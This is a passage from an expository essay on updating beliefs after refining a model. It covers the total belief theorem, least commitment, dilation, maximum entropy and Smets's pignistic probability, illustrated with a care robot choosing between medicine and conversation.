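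Dempster's conditioning is also questionable. If we condition each distribution in the credal set separately, the probability of "content" can be anything from 0 to 0.9, depending on how the 0.9 was divided. Dempster's rule gives exactly 0.9, the top of that range. Cuzzolin reports that Henry Kyburg proved a general result: the intervals from Dempster's rule always lie inside those from conditioning the whole set of distributions. So an agent that declined to divide a mass when it refined its model can still get a single probability after one observation.

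### The total belief theorem

The robot may also learn something about calm patients in particular. *The Total Belief Theorem* (Zhou and Cuzzolin, 2017) shows how to add such evidence without changing the coarse beliefs. The problem came up in computer vision, where a program has to match markers on a moving body from one image to the next. Rigid links between the markers help, but the evidence they provide depends on how the program matched the markers in the previous image. The program therefore has a separate belief function for each possible earlier match.

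Suppose the agent has one mass function on the coarse frame and another inside each cell. By the theorem, the refined frame then has a mass function that meets two constraints:

- Coarsening it gives the original coarse mass function.
- Conditioning it on any cell by Dempster's rule gives the mass function for that cell.

Each coarse state must have a positive plausibility, because conditioning on a cell that the agent has ruled out is undefined. Zhou and Cuzzolin leave this condition out of the theorem's statement, but their proof divides by that plausibility. We drop "nurse attending" from the example because it has probability 0 after a dose.

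The coarse masses are 0.9 on {calm} and 0.1 on {distressed}. Suppose a sensor indicates that the patient, if calm, is content, but it works only half the time and is otherwise uninformative. Inside the calm cell, this puts mass 0.5 on {content} and 0.5 on the undivided cell {content, sedated}. The second 0.5 represents ignorance and is not evidence of sedation. The distressed cell has only one member, which takes all of the cell's mass.

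The construction has three steps:

1. Extend the coarse masses vacuously. This gives 0.9 to {content, sedated} and 0.1 to {distressed}.
2. Embed the evidence about each cell in the whole frame by adding every state outside the cell to each set. The 0.5 on {content} moves to {content, distressed}, which amounts to "if the patient is calm, the patient is content". The 0.5 on the undivided cell moves to the whole frame. The evidence about "distressed" also moves to the whole frame, where it has no effect.
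3. Combine the results by Dempster's rule.

| Extended coarse mass | {content, distressed}: 0.5 | Whole frame: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {content, sedated}: 0.9 | {content}: 0.45 | {content, sedated}: 0.45 |
| {distressed}: 0.1 | {distressed}: 0.05 | {distressed}: 0.05 |

The refined masses are 0.45 on {content}, 0.45 on {content, sedated} and 0.1 on {distressed}. Coarsening gives back 0.9 on calm and 0.1 on distressed. Conditioning on the calm cell divides each 0.45 by 0.9, which gives back 0.5 and 0.5. The construction works in general because each extended set consists of whole cells and the embedded evidence leaves at least one state possible in every cell. The sets therefore always overlap, so κ is 0 and no mass moves from one coarse set to another.

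The sensor has raised the belief in "content" from 0 to 0.45 and lowered the plausibility of "sedated" from 0.9 to 0.45. If contentment is worth 1 and sedation is worth a smaller amount s, the medicine's expected utility lies between 0.45 + 0.45s and 0.9, where the lower limit used to be 0.9s. If talking is worth 0.6, the medicine is now sure to be better when s exceeds one third, instead of two thirds.

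### When the answer is unique

Zhou and Cuzzolin prove that the solution is unique if the coarse beliefs form an ordinary probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability. The mass of each set inside a cell is then its mass within that cell times the probability of the cell's coarse state. The robot example meets this condition, so 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 are the only masses that satisfy both constraints.

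When the coarse masses lie on larger sets, the solution may not be unique. Suppose the robot knows only that the patient is calm or distressed, and it refines "distressed" into "in pain" and "anxious". It gives 0.5 each to {content} and {sedated} inside the calm cell, and 0.5 each to {in pain} and {anxious} inside the distressed cell. The construction puts 0.25 on each of four sets: {content, in pain}, {content, anxious}, {sedated, in pain} and {sedated, anxious}. But putting 0.5 on {content, in pain} and 0.5 on {sedated, anxious} would also meet both constraints.

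Either answer could be right. Suppose the patient has received one of two drugs with equal probability. The first leaves a calm patient content and a distressed one in pain, while the second leaves a calm patient sedated and a distressed one anxious. The two-set answer is then correct, because which drug the patient received determines the outcome in both cells. The construction treats the evidence about different cells as independent, which neither constraint requires.

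In Zhou and Cuzzolin's example, the problem has 17 unknown masses and only 8 independent equations. In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) studies the same problem when the coarse sets that carry mass do not overlap. The agent can then solve the problem for each of these sets separately and weight the results by the coarse masses. Even in this case, several solutions may use the smallest possible number of sets, and Cuzzolin leaves a full description of them as an open problem.

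The theorem also covers only evidence about single cells. If the agent has evidence about unions of cells as well, the construction can violate both constraints. The theorem further assumes that the frame is exhaustive. Some versions of evidence theory allow mass on the empty set to represent the possibility that the truth lies outside the frame, and Zhou and Cuzzolin note that the theorem fails in these versions. So it does not extend directly to an agent that suspects its list of states is incomplete.

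### Jeffrey's rule

The probabilistic counterpart is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If P(c) is the probability of a coarse state and P(x | c) is the probability of a refined state within its cell, then

P′(x) = P(x | c) × P(c)

This is the only distribution that has the given coarse probabilities and the given proportions within each cell. Chang and Fung's one-to-four split of vehicles into tanks and trucks is an example of such proportions.

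Other generalisations of Jeffrey's rule to belief functions define conditioning differently, and some violate one of the constraints. Philippe Smets proposed two versions that preserve the coarse beliefs, but one only partly preserves the beliefs within cells. A later rule by Ma and colleagues uses Dempster's conditioning, as the total belief theorem does, but does not preserve the conditional beliefs.

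If the robot knows that exactly half of calm patients are content after a dose, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.45 to "content", 0.45 to "sedated" and 0.1 to "distressed". The numbers are the same as before, but the second 0.45 now belongs to "sedated" alone. The medicine is therefore worth exactly 0.45 + 0.45s, which was only the lower limit on its value when the second 0.45 was undivided.

If the robot has no evidence about sedation, Jeffrey's rule gives no answer until someone supplies P(content | calm). The total belief theorem still applies, because the robot can assign all the mass within the calm cell to the cell as a whole. The construction then returns the vacuous extension.

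## The least-commitment lift

The reason to prefer the vacuous extension to other conservative lifts is the least commitment principle, under which an agent should never believe anything more strongly than its evidence justifies. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, bases his version of evidence theory on this principle. In his example, you know only that someone has belief 0.3 in {a} and 0.5 in {b, c}, and you are ready to adopt that person's beliefs. Smets puts the remaining 0.2 on {a, b, c} and leaves the 0.5 on {b, c} undivided. You could instead put the 0.2 on {a, b}, but nothing you know favours b over c.

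In *Partially Specified Belief Functions* (1993), Moral and de Campos credit Hsia with proposing the principle as a way to complete a belief function when only some of its values are known. They credit Didier Dubois and Henri Prade with a related principle, minimum specificity, which picks the least informative function by a numerical score.

Smets also has an argument about total ignorance. Three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. You know that exactly one is true, but you can't read any of them. By symmetry, your beliefs in A, B and C all equal some number α. Smets says you also have no more reason to believe C than to believe "A or B", so your belief in "A or B" is α too. But belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B. So α is at least 2α, which makes it 0, and all the mass stays on {A, B, C}. A Bayesian would reject the assumption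 about "A or B", because two of the three papers seem more likely to include the true one than the third does.

### What "less committed" means

To apply the principle, we need a way to compare mass functions. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, list three orderings from earlier work by Yager and by Dubois and Prade. A mass function m₂ is at most as committed as m₁:

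- by plausibility, if every event is at least as plausible under m₂ as under m₁;
- by commonality, if every set has at least as much commonality under m₂, where the commonality of a set is the total mass of the sets that contain it;
- by specialization, if we can turn m₂ into m₁ by moving each mass to non-empty subsets of the set that carries it. We then call m₁ a specialization of m₂.

As Denœux notes, m₂ is at most as committed as m₁ in the plausibility ordering exactly when the credal set of m₂ contains that of m₁. Specialization implies the other two orderings, but neither implies specialization.

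The plausibility and commonality orderings can rank the same two mass functions in opposite ways. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, compare two mass functions on three states. The first puts 0.5 on {b} and 0.5 on {a, b, c}, while the second puts 0.5 on {a, b} and 0.5 on {b, c}. The plausibility of {a, c} is 0.5 under the first and 1 under the second, so the second is less committed by plausibility. But the commonality of {a, c} is 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second, so the first is less committed by commonality. Pichon and Denœux consider the orderings about equally reasonable and choose between them according to whether a solution exists and how easy it is to compute.

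Sometimes no least committed function exists. In an example from Moral and de Campos, an expert has belief 0.5 in each of {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Putting mass 0.5 on {b} and 0.5 on {a, c} satisfies this, as do the two similar assignments with a or c as the single state. Each state has belief 0 in at least one of these solutions. A least committed function would have to give every set the lowest belief that any solution gives it, so it would put no mass on single states. Each pair would then need a mass of 0.5, and the masses would sum to 1.5, which exceeds the allowed total of 1.

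The minimum specificity principle is a fallback. It minimises the sum of m(A)/|A|, where |A| is the number of states in A, so it favours mass on large sets. In the expert's case, the three solutions tie at 0.75. If we split c into two states, the solution with 0.5 on {a, b} and 0.5 on the set of c's two parts becomes the unique minimum, even though the expert has said nothing new. The least commitment principle compares beliefs without counting states, so the split doesn't change its result, and there is no unique answer before or after.

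### Why the vacuous extension is the least committed

Refinement avoids this difficulty. Let m be the coarse mass function and m′ any refined mass function that coarsens to m.

1. Coarsening moves the mass on each refined set B to the outer reduction of B, which we call A. Every member of B belongs to a cell that meets B, so B lies inside ρ(A).
2. For each coarse set A, the masses that coarsening moves to A therefore come from subsets of ρ(A), and they sum to m(A).
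3. The vacuous extension puts the whole of m(A) on ρ(A). We can recover m′ by dividing that mass among those subsets in the amounts they have under m′.

So every conservative lift is a specialization of the vacuous extension, which makes the vacuous extension the least committed under all three orderings. For example, dividing the medicine's mass of 0.9 on {content, sedated} equally between the two states is a specialization.

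Moral and de Campos prove a more general result that also applies here. If the intersection of every two sets with known beliefs also has a known belief, and the beliefs are consistent, then a least committed function exists. The images of coarse sets meet this condition, since ρ(A) ∩ ρ(B) = ρ(A ∩ B). The expert's three pairs do not, because {a, b} and {b, c} intersect in {b}, for which the expert gave no belief.

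There is also a version for ordinary probabilities. If the coarse beliefs are a probability distribution P, the credal set of the vacuous extension contains every refined distribution that preserves the probability of each cell. The bounds for an event E are:

- lower probability of E = the sum of P(c) over the cells that lie wholly inside E
- upper probability of E = the sum of P(c) over the cells that share at least one member with E

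Both bounds are attainable. We reach the lower one by putting each cell's probability on a member outside E whenever the cell has one. After a conversation, for example, the probability of "content or distressed" is at least 0.4, which is the probability of the distressed cell, and at most 1. Destercke and Dubois call the corresponding principle in imprecise probability theory natural extension.

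### When news makes a probability less precise

The lift preserves the old probabilities when the agent refines its model, but the agent's next observation may undo this. Suppose the coarse model describes the toss of a fair coin. Someone also tosses a second coin of unknown bias, and the agent will hear whether the two coins match. The refined model splits each outcome of the first coin into two states, one where the coins match and one where they don't. The vacuous extension assigns 0.5 to the two heads states together and 0.5 to the two tails states together.

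Let p be the second coin's probability of heads, and suppose the tosses are independent. The probability of heads and a match is p/2, and that of tails and a match is (1 − p)/2. A match therefore has probability 1/2, and

P(heads | match) = (p/2) / (1/2) = p

Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the probability of heads. If the coins don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − p, which has the same range. Either way, the agent goes from an exact probability of 0.5 to knowing nothing about the fair coin. This is called dilation. (The vacuous extension doesn't assume independent tosses, but dropping the assumption can't widen the range any further.)

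*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the agent can pay 0.4 for a bet that returns 1 if the fair coin lands heads. Before the news, the bet has an expected gain of 0.1 under every distribution in the agent's credal set. After either piece of news, it has an expected loss under some of them, so an agent that accepts only bets that are favourable under every distribution would turn it down. If the agent foresaw this, it would have a reason to avoid the news.

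Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation requires the credal set to include at least one distribution under which the event and the news are independent. The proof is simple when the event starts with an exact probability. If the news raises that probability under one distribution and lowers it under another, it leaves the probability unchanged under some mixture of the two. So dilation happens when the agent can't tell whether the news supports the event or counts against it. A match is evidence for heads if the second coin favours heads, but evidence for tails if it favours tails.

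Defenders of credal sets therefore see the wide interval as an accurate report of what the agent knows. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, think that whether the widening is a problem depends on what the interval is for. If the interval estimates some true probability, it is troubling that learning a result is sure to widen it. But if its ends are the prices at which an agent would bet, a wider interval only means that the agent declines some bets.

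The intervals also omit how the two probabilities of heads are related. The probability is p after a match and 1 − p after a mismatch, so the two always average 0.5. The credal set contains this constraint, but an agent that keeps only the intervals loses it.

Dilation can be much milder if the agent has some relevant evidence. Suppose the care robot refines its model by whether the patient is quiet. If it knows nothing about how quietness relates to calm, seeing a quiet patient after a conversation spreads the probability of "calm" from 0.6 to the interval from 0 to 1. If it instead knows that between 40% and 60% of calm patients are quiet, and that the same bounds hold for distressed patients, the interval is only 0.5 to 0.69.

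### Updating by Dempster's rule instead

Another response to dilation is to change the updating rule. Under Dempster's rule, the fair coin keeps its probability of 0.5 after either piece of news, because each mass of 0.5 moves to the matching or non-matching state. But this rule can cause a worse problem, which Gong and Meng illustrate with three prisoners.

One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, has been chosen at random to receive parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to receive parole, the guard can name either B or C, and we don't know how the guard would choose. So the refinement splits only the state "A receives parole", and its mass of 1/3 stays undivided between the two new states.

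The guard names B. Let δ be the probability that the guard names B when free to choose. A's probability of parole is then δ/(1 + δ), which lies between 0 and 1/2. Naming C would give the same range, so the original 1/3 dilates. Dempster's rule makes A's probability exactly 1/2 in both cases, which would require the guard, when free to choose, always to name B and also always to name C. The stricter rule that discards any mass not wholly inside the evidence gives 0 in both cases, which is just as inconsistent.

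An agent that follows Dempster's rule here can be led into a sure loss. Before the guard answers, it would accept 0.4 to sell a bet that pays 1 if A receives parole, because it values the bet at only 1/3. After either answer, it values the bet at 1/2 and would buy it back for 0.45. It has then lost 0.05 whether or not A receives parole. Gong and Meng show that conditioning every distribution in the credal set separately never leads to a sure loss. However, that method is also the most prone to dilation.

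Smets defends Dempster's rule with the example of a broken circuit. You believe to degree 0.4 that it came from factory A and 0.6 that it came from factory B. You then learn that A paints its circuits green and B paints them white or pink, and you think colour has nothing to do with failure. A sensor then reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Dempster's rule moves all 0.6 from {white, pink} to {white}, so your belief in A stays at 0.4, and Smets sees no reason for it to change. On a probabilistic view it should usually rise, because the report rules out some of the ways the circuit could have come from B, but Smets replies that the broken circuit was not drawn at random.

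His reply doesn't remove the asymmetry. If the sensor had reported pink, your belief in A would have fallen to 0. So the reading can lower your belief in A but never raise it. If we condition each distribution separately, the probability of A after "not pink" lies between 0.4 and 1, depending on how many of B's circuits are pink. Dempster's rule gives 0.4, which is correct only if none of B's circuits are pink.

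Gong and Meng argue that the right rule depends on how the information arose. They use an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if a boxer beat a wrestler. If the witness saw both events and could have reported the opposite, conditioning each distribution makes sense. If the witness instead means that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer's chance of winning is 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. The robot's observations of its patients are nearly always of the first kind.

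Other writers have looked for different rules. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one motive for studying rules under which intervals can narrow. Gong and Meng find guaranteed narrowing as strange as dilation. If every possible observation would rule out the same values, the agent could have ruled them out before observing anything. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead adds levels of confidence on top of the credal set. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level yields ordinary confidences that in effect do not dilate. Part of this solution rests on a conjecture.

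### Learning from a vacuous start

An agent that starts with a fully vacuous credal set may also be unable to learn from data, a problem called belief inertia. Suppose the robot wants to know what share of the patients calmed by the medicine are sedated. Its credal set contains a distribution for every possible share, and each distribution treats its share as fixed. The robot then sees 100 sedated patients in a row. This eliminates only the distribution with a share of exactly 0. The run was extremely unlikely under the distribution with a share of 1%, but that distribution stays in the set and still gives the next patient a 0.01 probability of being sedated.

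If each distribution spreads its probability over many shares, observing patients can change it. But if the set contains every such distribution, some of them put almost all their probability on 1%, and observing 100 patients will hardly change them. For any finite amount of data, the set contains distributions that change so little that the interval stays almost as wide as before. So observing patients narrows the interval for the medicine's expected utility only if the robot doesn't start out completely ignorant.

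Gong and Meng prove a general result of this kind. If an event's probability starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and every distribution gives the evidence a positive probability bounded away from 0, then conditioning each distribution leaves the interval at 0 to 1. Dempster's rule can narrow the interval, but it risks sure loss, which conditioning each distribution avoids. Gong and Meng regard avoiding sure loss and being able to update from complete ignorance as basic requirements, but none of the three rules they study meets both.

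The usual remedy is a near-vacuous prior, and the best known is Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. It admits every initial estimate t of the share, strictly between 0 and 1, but gives them all the same limited weight w, as if each came from w earlier patients. After r sedated patients out of n, an estimate becomes

(r + wt) / (n + w)

This ranges from r/(n + w) to (r + w)/(n + w) over all values of t. With no data the interval is 0 to 1, so the robot starts out ignorant about the next patient. With w = 2, seeing 8 sedated patients out of 10 narrows it to between 0.67 and 0.83, and 80 out of 100 narrows it to between 0.78 and 0.80.

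The drawback is that someone has to choose w. A larger value makes the robot learn more slowly, and no evidence about sedation determines the right one. Excluding the stubborn distributions is also a commitment that the robot's evidence doesn't justify. This commitment seems small and worth making so that the robot can learn, but the least commitment principle, applied strictly, rules it out.

### Acts that the lift leaves unranked

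A credal set can give different acts overlapping ranges of expected utility. Suppose sedation is worth 0.5 and contentment 1, and that talking can produce contentment but not sedation. Talking then has an expected utility of exactly 0.6, while the medicine's ranges from 0.45 to 0.9. The medicine is better under some distributions and worse under others, so the robot's beliefs don't rank the two.

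Two acts can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap. Suppose the robot could give the medicine with a warm blanket that adds 0.01 under every distribution. The intervals for the medicine with and without the blanket would overlap almost completely, but the medicine with the blanket would be better under every distribution in the set. The comparison fails only when different distributions favour different acts. Even a partial ranking can be useful, because the robot can rule out calling the nurse, which is worth 0.5, if talking is always better.

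Defenders of credal sets count the missing comparison as a merit, because a complete ranking would have to come from something other than the evidence. A designer can also use it to see what to find out, which is whether more than a third of the patients the medicine calms are content, since only then is it better than talking. Once the robot has seen 80 sedated patients out of 100, the near-vacuous prior puts the medicine between about 0.54 and 0.55, so talking is better.

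Critics reply that the robot has to do something in the meantime, and that a series of arbitrary choices between unranked acts can leave it worse off. Suppose the robot plans to talk, then switches to the medicine, then switches to a third plan, talking after a pointless delay, which is worth 0.59. Neither switch goes against its ranking, yet it ends with a plan worse than the first under every distribution. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, but its choices then depend on its past plans as well as its present beliefs.

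The principle covers beliefs but not missing utilities. We can treat those the same way by letting the utility of sedation, s, take any value from 0 to 1. Even if the robot knew that exactly 80% of calm patients were sedated, the medicine's expected utility could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.9. For the medicine to be better than talking, s would have to be above about 0.58.

Smets accepts the least-commitment principle but still ranks all acts. He separates the beliefs an agent holds from the probabilities it uses to bet. The agent leaves the mass function undivided until it has to act, then derives a single probability distribution from it and maximises expected utility. Others who accept the principle keep the credal set and complete the ranking with a worst-case rule.

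## The maximum-entropy lift

A credal set can leave the care robot without a best act, whereas a single probability distribution ranks every act. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general rule for choosing one. Among all the distributions that fit what the agent knows, it should adopt the one with the highest entropy:

H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution leaves about the state. It is 0 when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally probable. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

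### Jaynes's principle

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) started from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He argued that maximizing entropy meets this requirement by selecting the distribution that "assumes the least" about what is unknown. Any other distribution that fits the information has lower entropy, so using it implies more certainty than the information supports.

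That argument works only if entropy measures information in the ordinary sense. Hunter (2013) argues in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* that it does. The information we get from learning two independent facts should be the sum of the information we get from each. If the information in an event depends continuously on its probability, only a multiple of −log P has this property, and averaging −log P over the states gives the entropy.

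The maximum-entropy principle resembles least commitment, as Smets noted, but it must select a single distribution. It also uses only what Jaynes called testable information, which is information we can check any proposed distribution against. For example, "at least 90% of calm patients are content" is testable, but a nurse's remark that the medicine makes people dopey isn't testable until someone expresses it as a number.

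### Deriving the equal split

Suppose the robot keeps the coarse probability P(c) of every cell. A refined state x in the cell of c then has probability P′(x) = P(c) × P′(x | c). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the refined states gives the chain rule for entropy:

H(P′) = H(P) + Σ_c P(c) × (entropy of P′ within the cell of c)

The robot can't change H(P), so it has to maximise the entropy within each cell. For a cell with k members, that entropy is log k minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the actual shares from equal shares. The divergence is zero only when the shares are equal, so the maximum is unique:

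P′(x) = P(c) / k

For the medicine, the maximum-entropy lift gives 0.45 to "content", 0.45 to "sedated" and 0.1 to "distressed". The coarse distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Splitting "calm" equally adds 0.9 bits, while splitting it one to four would add only 0.65 bits.

If contentment is worth 1 and sedation 0.5, the medicine is now worth 0.675. Talking is worth 0.6 if the robot knows that it never sedates anyone, so the medicine ranks higher, whereas the credal set left the two acts unranked. Without that information, the lift splits "calm" equally after a conversation too, as if talking and the medicine were equally likely to sedate a patient they calm.

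A single distribution also avoids dilation and the sure losses that Dempster's rule can cause. In the three prisoners puzzle, the equal split makes the guard equally likely to name B or C when either answer would be true. Prisoner A's chance of parole then stays at 1/3 after either answer. Zhou and Feng get the same 1/3 in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, for a version where one prisoner is to be executed.

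### Unequal shares

The equal split is a special case of a more general rule. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, defines entropy relative to a measure M, which assigns each state a positive weight:

H_M(P) = Σₓ P(x) log(M(x) / P(x))

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary entropy. Otherwise the derivation is the same, except that the divergence within each cell is now from M's shares. The maximum gives each refined state its share of M within the cell:

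P′(x) = P(c) × M(x) / (total of M over the cell of c)

M can be a natural count of outcomes, such as one for each face of a die. It can also be a known prior distribution, in which case maximising entropy relative to M changes the prior as little as the constraints allow. Suppose another ward's records show that 80 of the 100 patients calmed by the medicine were sedated. With weights of 20 for "content" and 80 for "sedated", the robot assigns them probabilities of 0.18 and 0.72. The medicine is then worth 0.54, so the robot should talk. This is Jeffrey's rule, with the proportions taken from M.

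So the choice of M can determine what the robot does, and the maximum-entropy principle doesn't specify M. Hunter treats ordinary maximum entropy as the relative version with a uniform prior assumed. Grünwald considers the case with no available M by far the most problematic, because the results then depend on how the agent represents the situation.

Even a good prior may not determine the shares. John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the relative-entropy rule from four axioms. The fourth requires that new information about the probabilities of cells leave the proportions within them unchanged. Hunter discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If you learn that a coin has a physical probability of 2/3 of landing heads, you have reason to doubt that it came from the US mint, even supposing the next flip lands heads. Similarly, learning that a drug calms 90% of patients rather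 than 60% might suggest that it works by sedating them. Hunter thinks defenders have a plausible response but doesn't set it out. He relies on the information argument, since it would be circular to accept the axiom because maximum entropy satisfies it and then use the axiom to support maximum entropy.

### Keeping the old probabilities or starting again

After a refinement, the agent can apply maximum entropy in two ways. It can hold the old cell probabilities fixed, as above, or it can discard them and maximise entropy again over the refined states.

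The two procedures agree if the old probabilities are evidence. If records show that the medicine calms 90% of patients, that figure constrains the refined model as well. The procedures differ when the old probabilities only expressed a lack of evidence. Suppose the robot has no data about a new herbal tea, except that it leaves every patient either calm or distressed. In the coarse model, maximum entropy gives each state a probability of 1/2. After the refinement, the procedures give different answers.

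| Procedure | Content | Sedated | Distressed | Calm in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cell probabilities fixed | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximise afresh | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Only the first procedure is conservative. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) gives an example of the second. If all we know is that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, maximum entropy makes it 0.5. If we distinguish plant life from animal life, there are four combinations, three of which include life, and the probability of life rises to 0.75.

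Grünwald shows that maximising afresh is equivalent to changing M in the coarse model. An agent that gave "calm" a weight of 2 and "distressed" a weight of 1 would assign "calm" a probability of 2/3 without refining its model. Maximising afresh therefore treats the discovery of a distinction within "calm" as a reason to have given "calm" more weight from the start, and people disagree about whether that is reasonable.

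Deciding what counts as a constraint also takes judgement. People usually set expected values equal to observed averages, but Uffink (1996) shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. If the robot's 0.9 came from only ten patients, holding it exactly fixed treats it as more precise than the data justify.

Jaeger also objects that a bare constraint leaves out how the information arose. Suppose we hear that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value nearest to an even chance. Jaeger finds 0.75 more natural, because such a range probably came from an observed frequency of 0.75 with a margin on each side. Or suppose one party has at least 5% of the vote and its only rival has at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives the first party 45%, but if these figures come from a partial count with 60% of the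 votes in, a sensible forecast is about 8%. Defenders can reply that the principle assumes the constraints are all the agent knows. But agents usually know more, and the robot would make the same mistake if a doctor told it that between 60% and 90% of calm patients are sedated.

### Smets's two levels

Smets reaches the equal split by another route, through his separation of beliefs from betting probabilities. He calls the two levels credal and pignistic. (*Pignus* is Latin for a bet.) When the robot has to act, it computes the pignistic probability of each state by dividing every mass equally among the members of its set:

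BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, summed over the sets A that contain x

For the vacuous extension of a probability distribution, the pignistic probability of a state in a cell c with k members is P(c)/k. Maximum entropy with a uniform M gives the same probability.

Smets justifies the rule with an example. Two friends will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink, either coke, wine or beer. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend's choice and average them, or average your beliefs about the two friends first and derive betting probabilities from the result. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer, which he calls linearity. He adds two more axioms, that renaming the states does not change their probabilities and that an impossible event has probability zero.

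These axioms lead to the formula in three steps. By linearity, we can treat each mass separately, as if the agent were certain that the true state lies in the set carrying that mass. The states outside the set are then impossible and get none of the mass. Since renaming the states inside the set makes no difference, they get equal shares. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013) extends the derivation to other measures of belief, and Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept linearity.

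Maximum entropy violates linearity. Suppose the first friend wants coke or wine, the second wants wine or beer, and you know nothing else. If you apply either rule to each friend separately and average the results, wine gets probability 1/2, and coke and beer get 1/4 each. If you average your beliefs first, the pignistic probabilities stay the same, but the credal set now includes the distribution that gives each drink 1/3, and maximum entropy selects it. You would then have no reason to prefer wine, even though it is the only drink both friends might want. The two rules agree on a vacuously extended probability distribution, but they can disagree when the sets that carry mass overlap.

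They can also disagree after new evidence. If a blood test rules out sedation after a dose, Dempster's rule gives "content" 0.9, the top of the range the credal set allows. A robot that had already split the 0.9 equally would get 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Smets's robot never assigned 0.45 to sedation as a belief, so it keeps the full 0.9 when the test rules sedation out.

*Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) applies the pignistic rule to an agent that knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set. It finds that the result is an average over that set, with equal weight on every distribution. For the coin with a probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, this gives Jaeger's 0.75.

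### Alarms and circuits

Smets's main example of betting from ignorance is a guard in a power plant. Two alarms go off that the guard has never heard of. In the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing about either circuit, so the pignistic probability is 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. According to the next page, C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1.

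A Bayesian who had assigned 1/2 and 1/3 would now have to change at least one of them, with no evidence about which. In Smets's scheme, the guard changes neither. The guard's beliefs in C1 and D1 were both 0, and equivalent propositions should have equal belief. The betting probabilities differ because the guard computed them on different betting frames, the sets of states on which an agent can place separate stakes. Two states that must always carry the same stake count as one. By that test, a robot using the pulled-back utility would never need to split "calm", because every act has the same utility for content and sedated patients.

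But someone can profit by betting against the guard on both frames. The guard would pay 0.48 for a bet that returns 1 if C1 holds, and would sell for 0.35 a bet that returns 1 if D1 holds. The payouts always cancel, so the guard loses 0.13 whatever state the circuits are in. Zhou and Feng cite a 1998 paper by Paul Snow for the general point that separating betting from belief exposes an agent to such losses. Smets could reply that a guard who expects both bets should use one frame for both, but the guard may not expect the second offer.

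Zhou and Feng fix this by replacing the equal split with a prior over the refined states, which then plays the role of M within each set. They also adjust the prior when the agent coarsens its frame, so that the betting probabilities agree. In the power plant example, C1 then gets 1/3, as D1 does. But somebody must supply the prior, and the guard didn't have one.

### A symmetric guess used as a frequency

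Once the robot has assigned 0.45 each to "content" and "sedated", it uses those numbers just as it would if half of a thousand calm patients had turned out to be sedated. Critics object that this treats a guess based on symmetry as a measurement.

Jaynes answered that maximum entropy is connected to frequencies. Among the possible sequences of 100 calm patients, about 10²⁹ contain exactly 50 sedated patients, while about 1.7 × 10¹³ contain exactly 10. In general, the maximum-entropy distribution matches the frequencies that can arise in the most ways. But this is a reason to expect those frequencies only if the sequences are about equally likely, which is itself a symmetry assumption. Jaynes accepted that the prediction is reliable only when the agent's information includes every constraint that affects the outcome.

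The objection is more serious when the robot considers many patients at once. With no information about how patients resemble one another, maximum entropy treats them as independent. For 10,000 calm patients, it gives a probability above 99.99% that between 4,800 and 5,200 are sedated, though the robot has never observed one. The robot also doesn't learn from experience. After it sees 100 sedated patients in a row, the probability that the next is sedated is still 1/2. Averaging uniformly over all possible shares of sedated patients also starts at 1/2, but after the same 100 patients it would give 101/102.

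Jaynes would take such a run as a sign that the robot's information was incomplete. Around 1900, classical physics combined with what we would now call maximum entropy gave wrong values for the heat capacities of materials. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, so the failure was an early clue to quantum theory. The principle is useful in this way to a scientist who is free to revise the model, but a robot that only updates its distribution would not notice anything wrong. Jaynes (1990) warned against mistaking one's own state of knowledge for a property of nature, which he called the "Mind Projection Fallacy".

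The defenders' other reply is that any act requires some weights. Jaynes pointed out that once we have fixed the losses and the data, only the prior probabilities can decide between the admissible options. Smets likewise holds that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility under some probability distribution will behave irrationally. If sedation is worth 0.5, a robot that chooses the medicine over talking acts as if at least a third of the patients it calms are content, whether or not it computes that fraction.

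This reply supports having weights, but it doesn't show that they should be equal, because any share above a third leads to the same choice. The argument for equal weights depends on the symmetry between the two states, which a robot may have reason to reject if it knows what sedation is and that it has just given a drug. Grünwald suggests treating the maximum-entropy distribution as a strategy that limits the worst-case loss in a particular prediction game, so it need not be a good estimate of the true probabilities and may suit only some decisions.

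## The minimax lift

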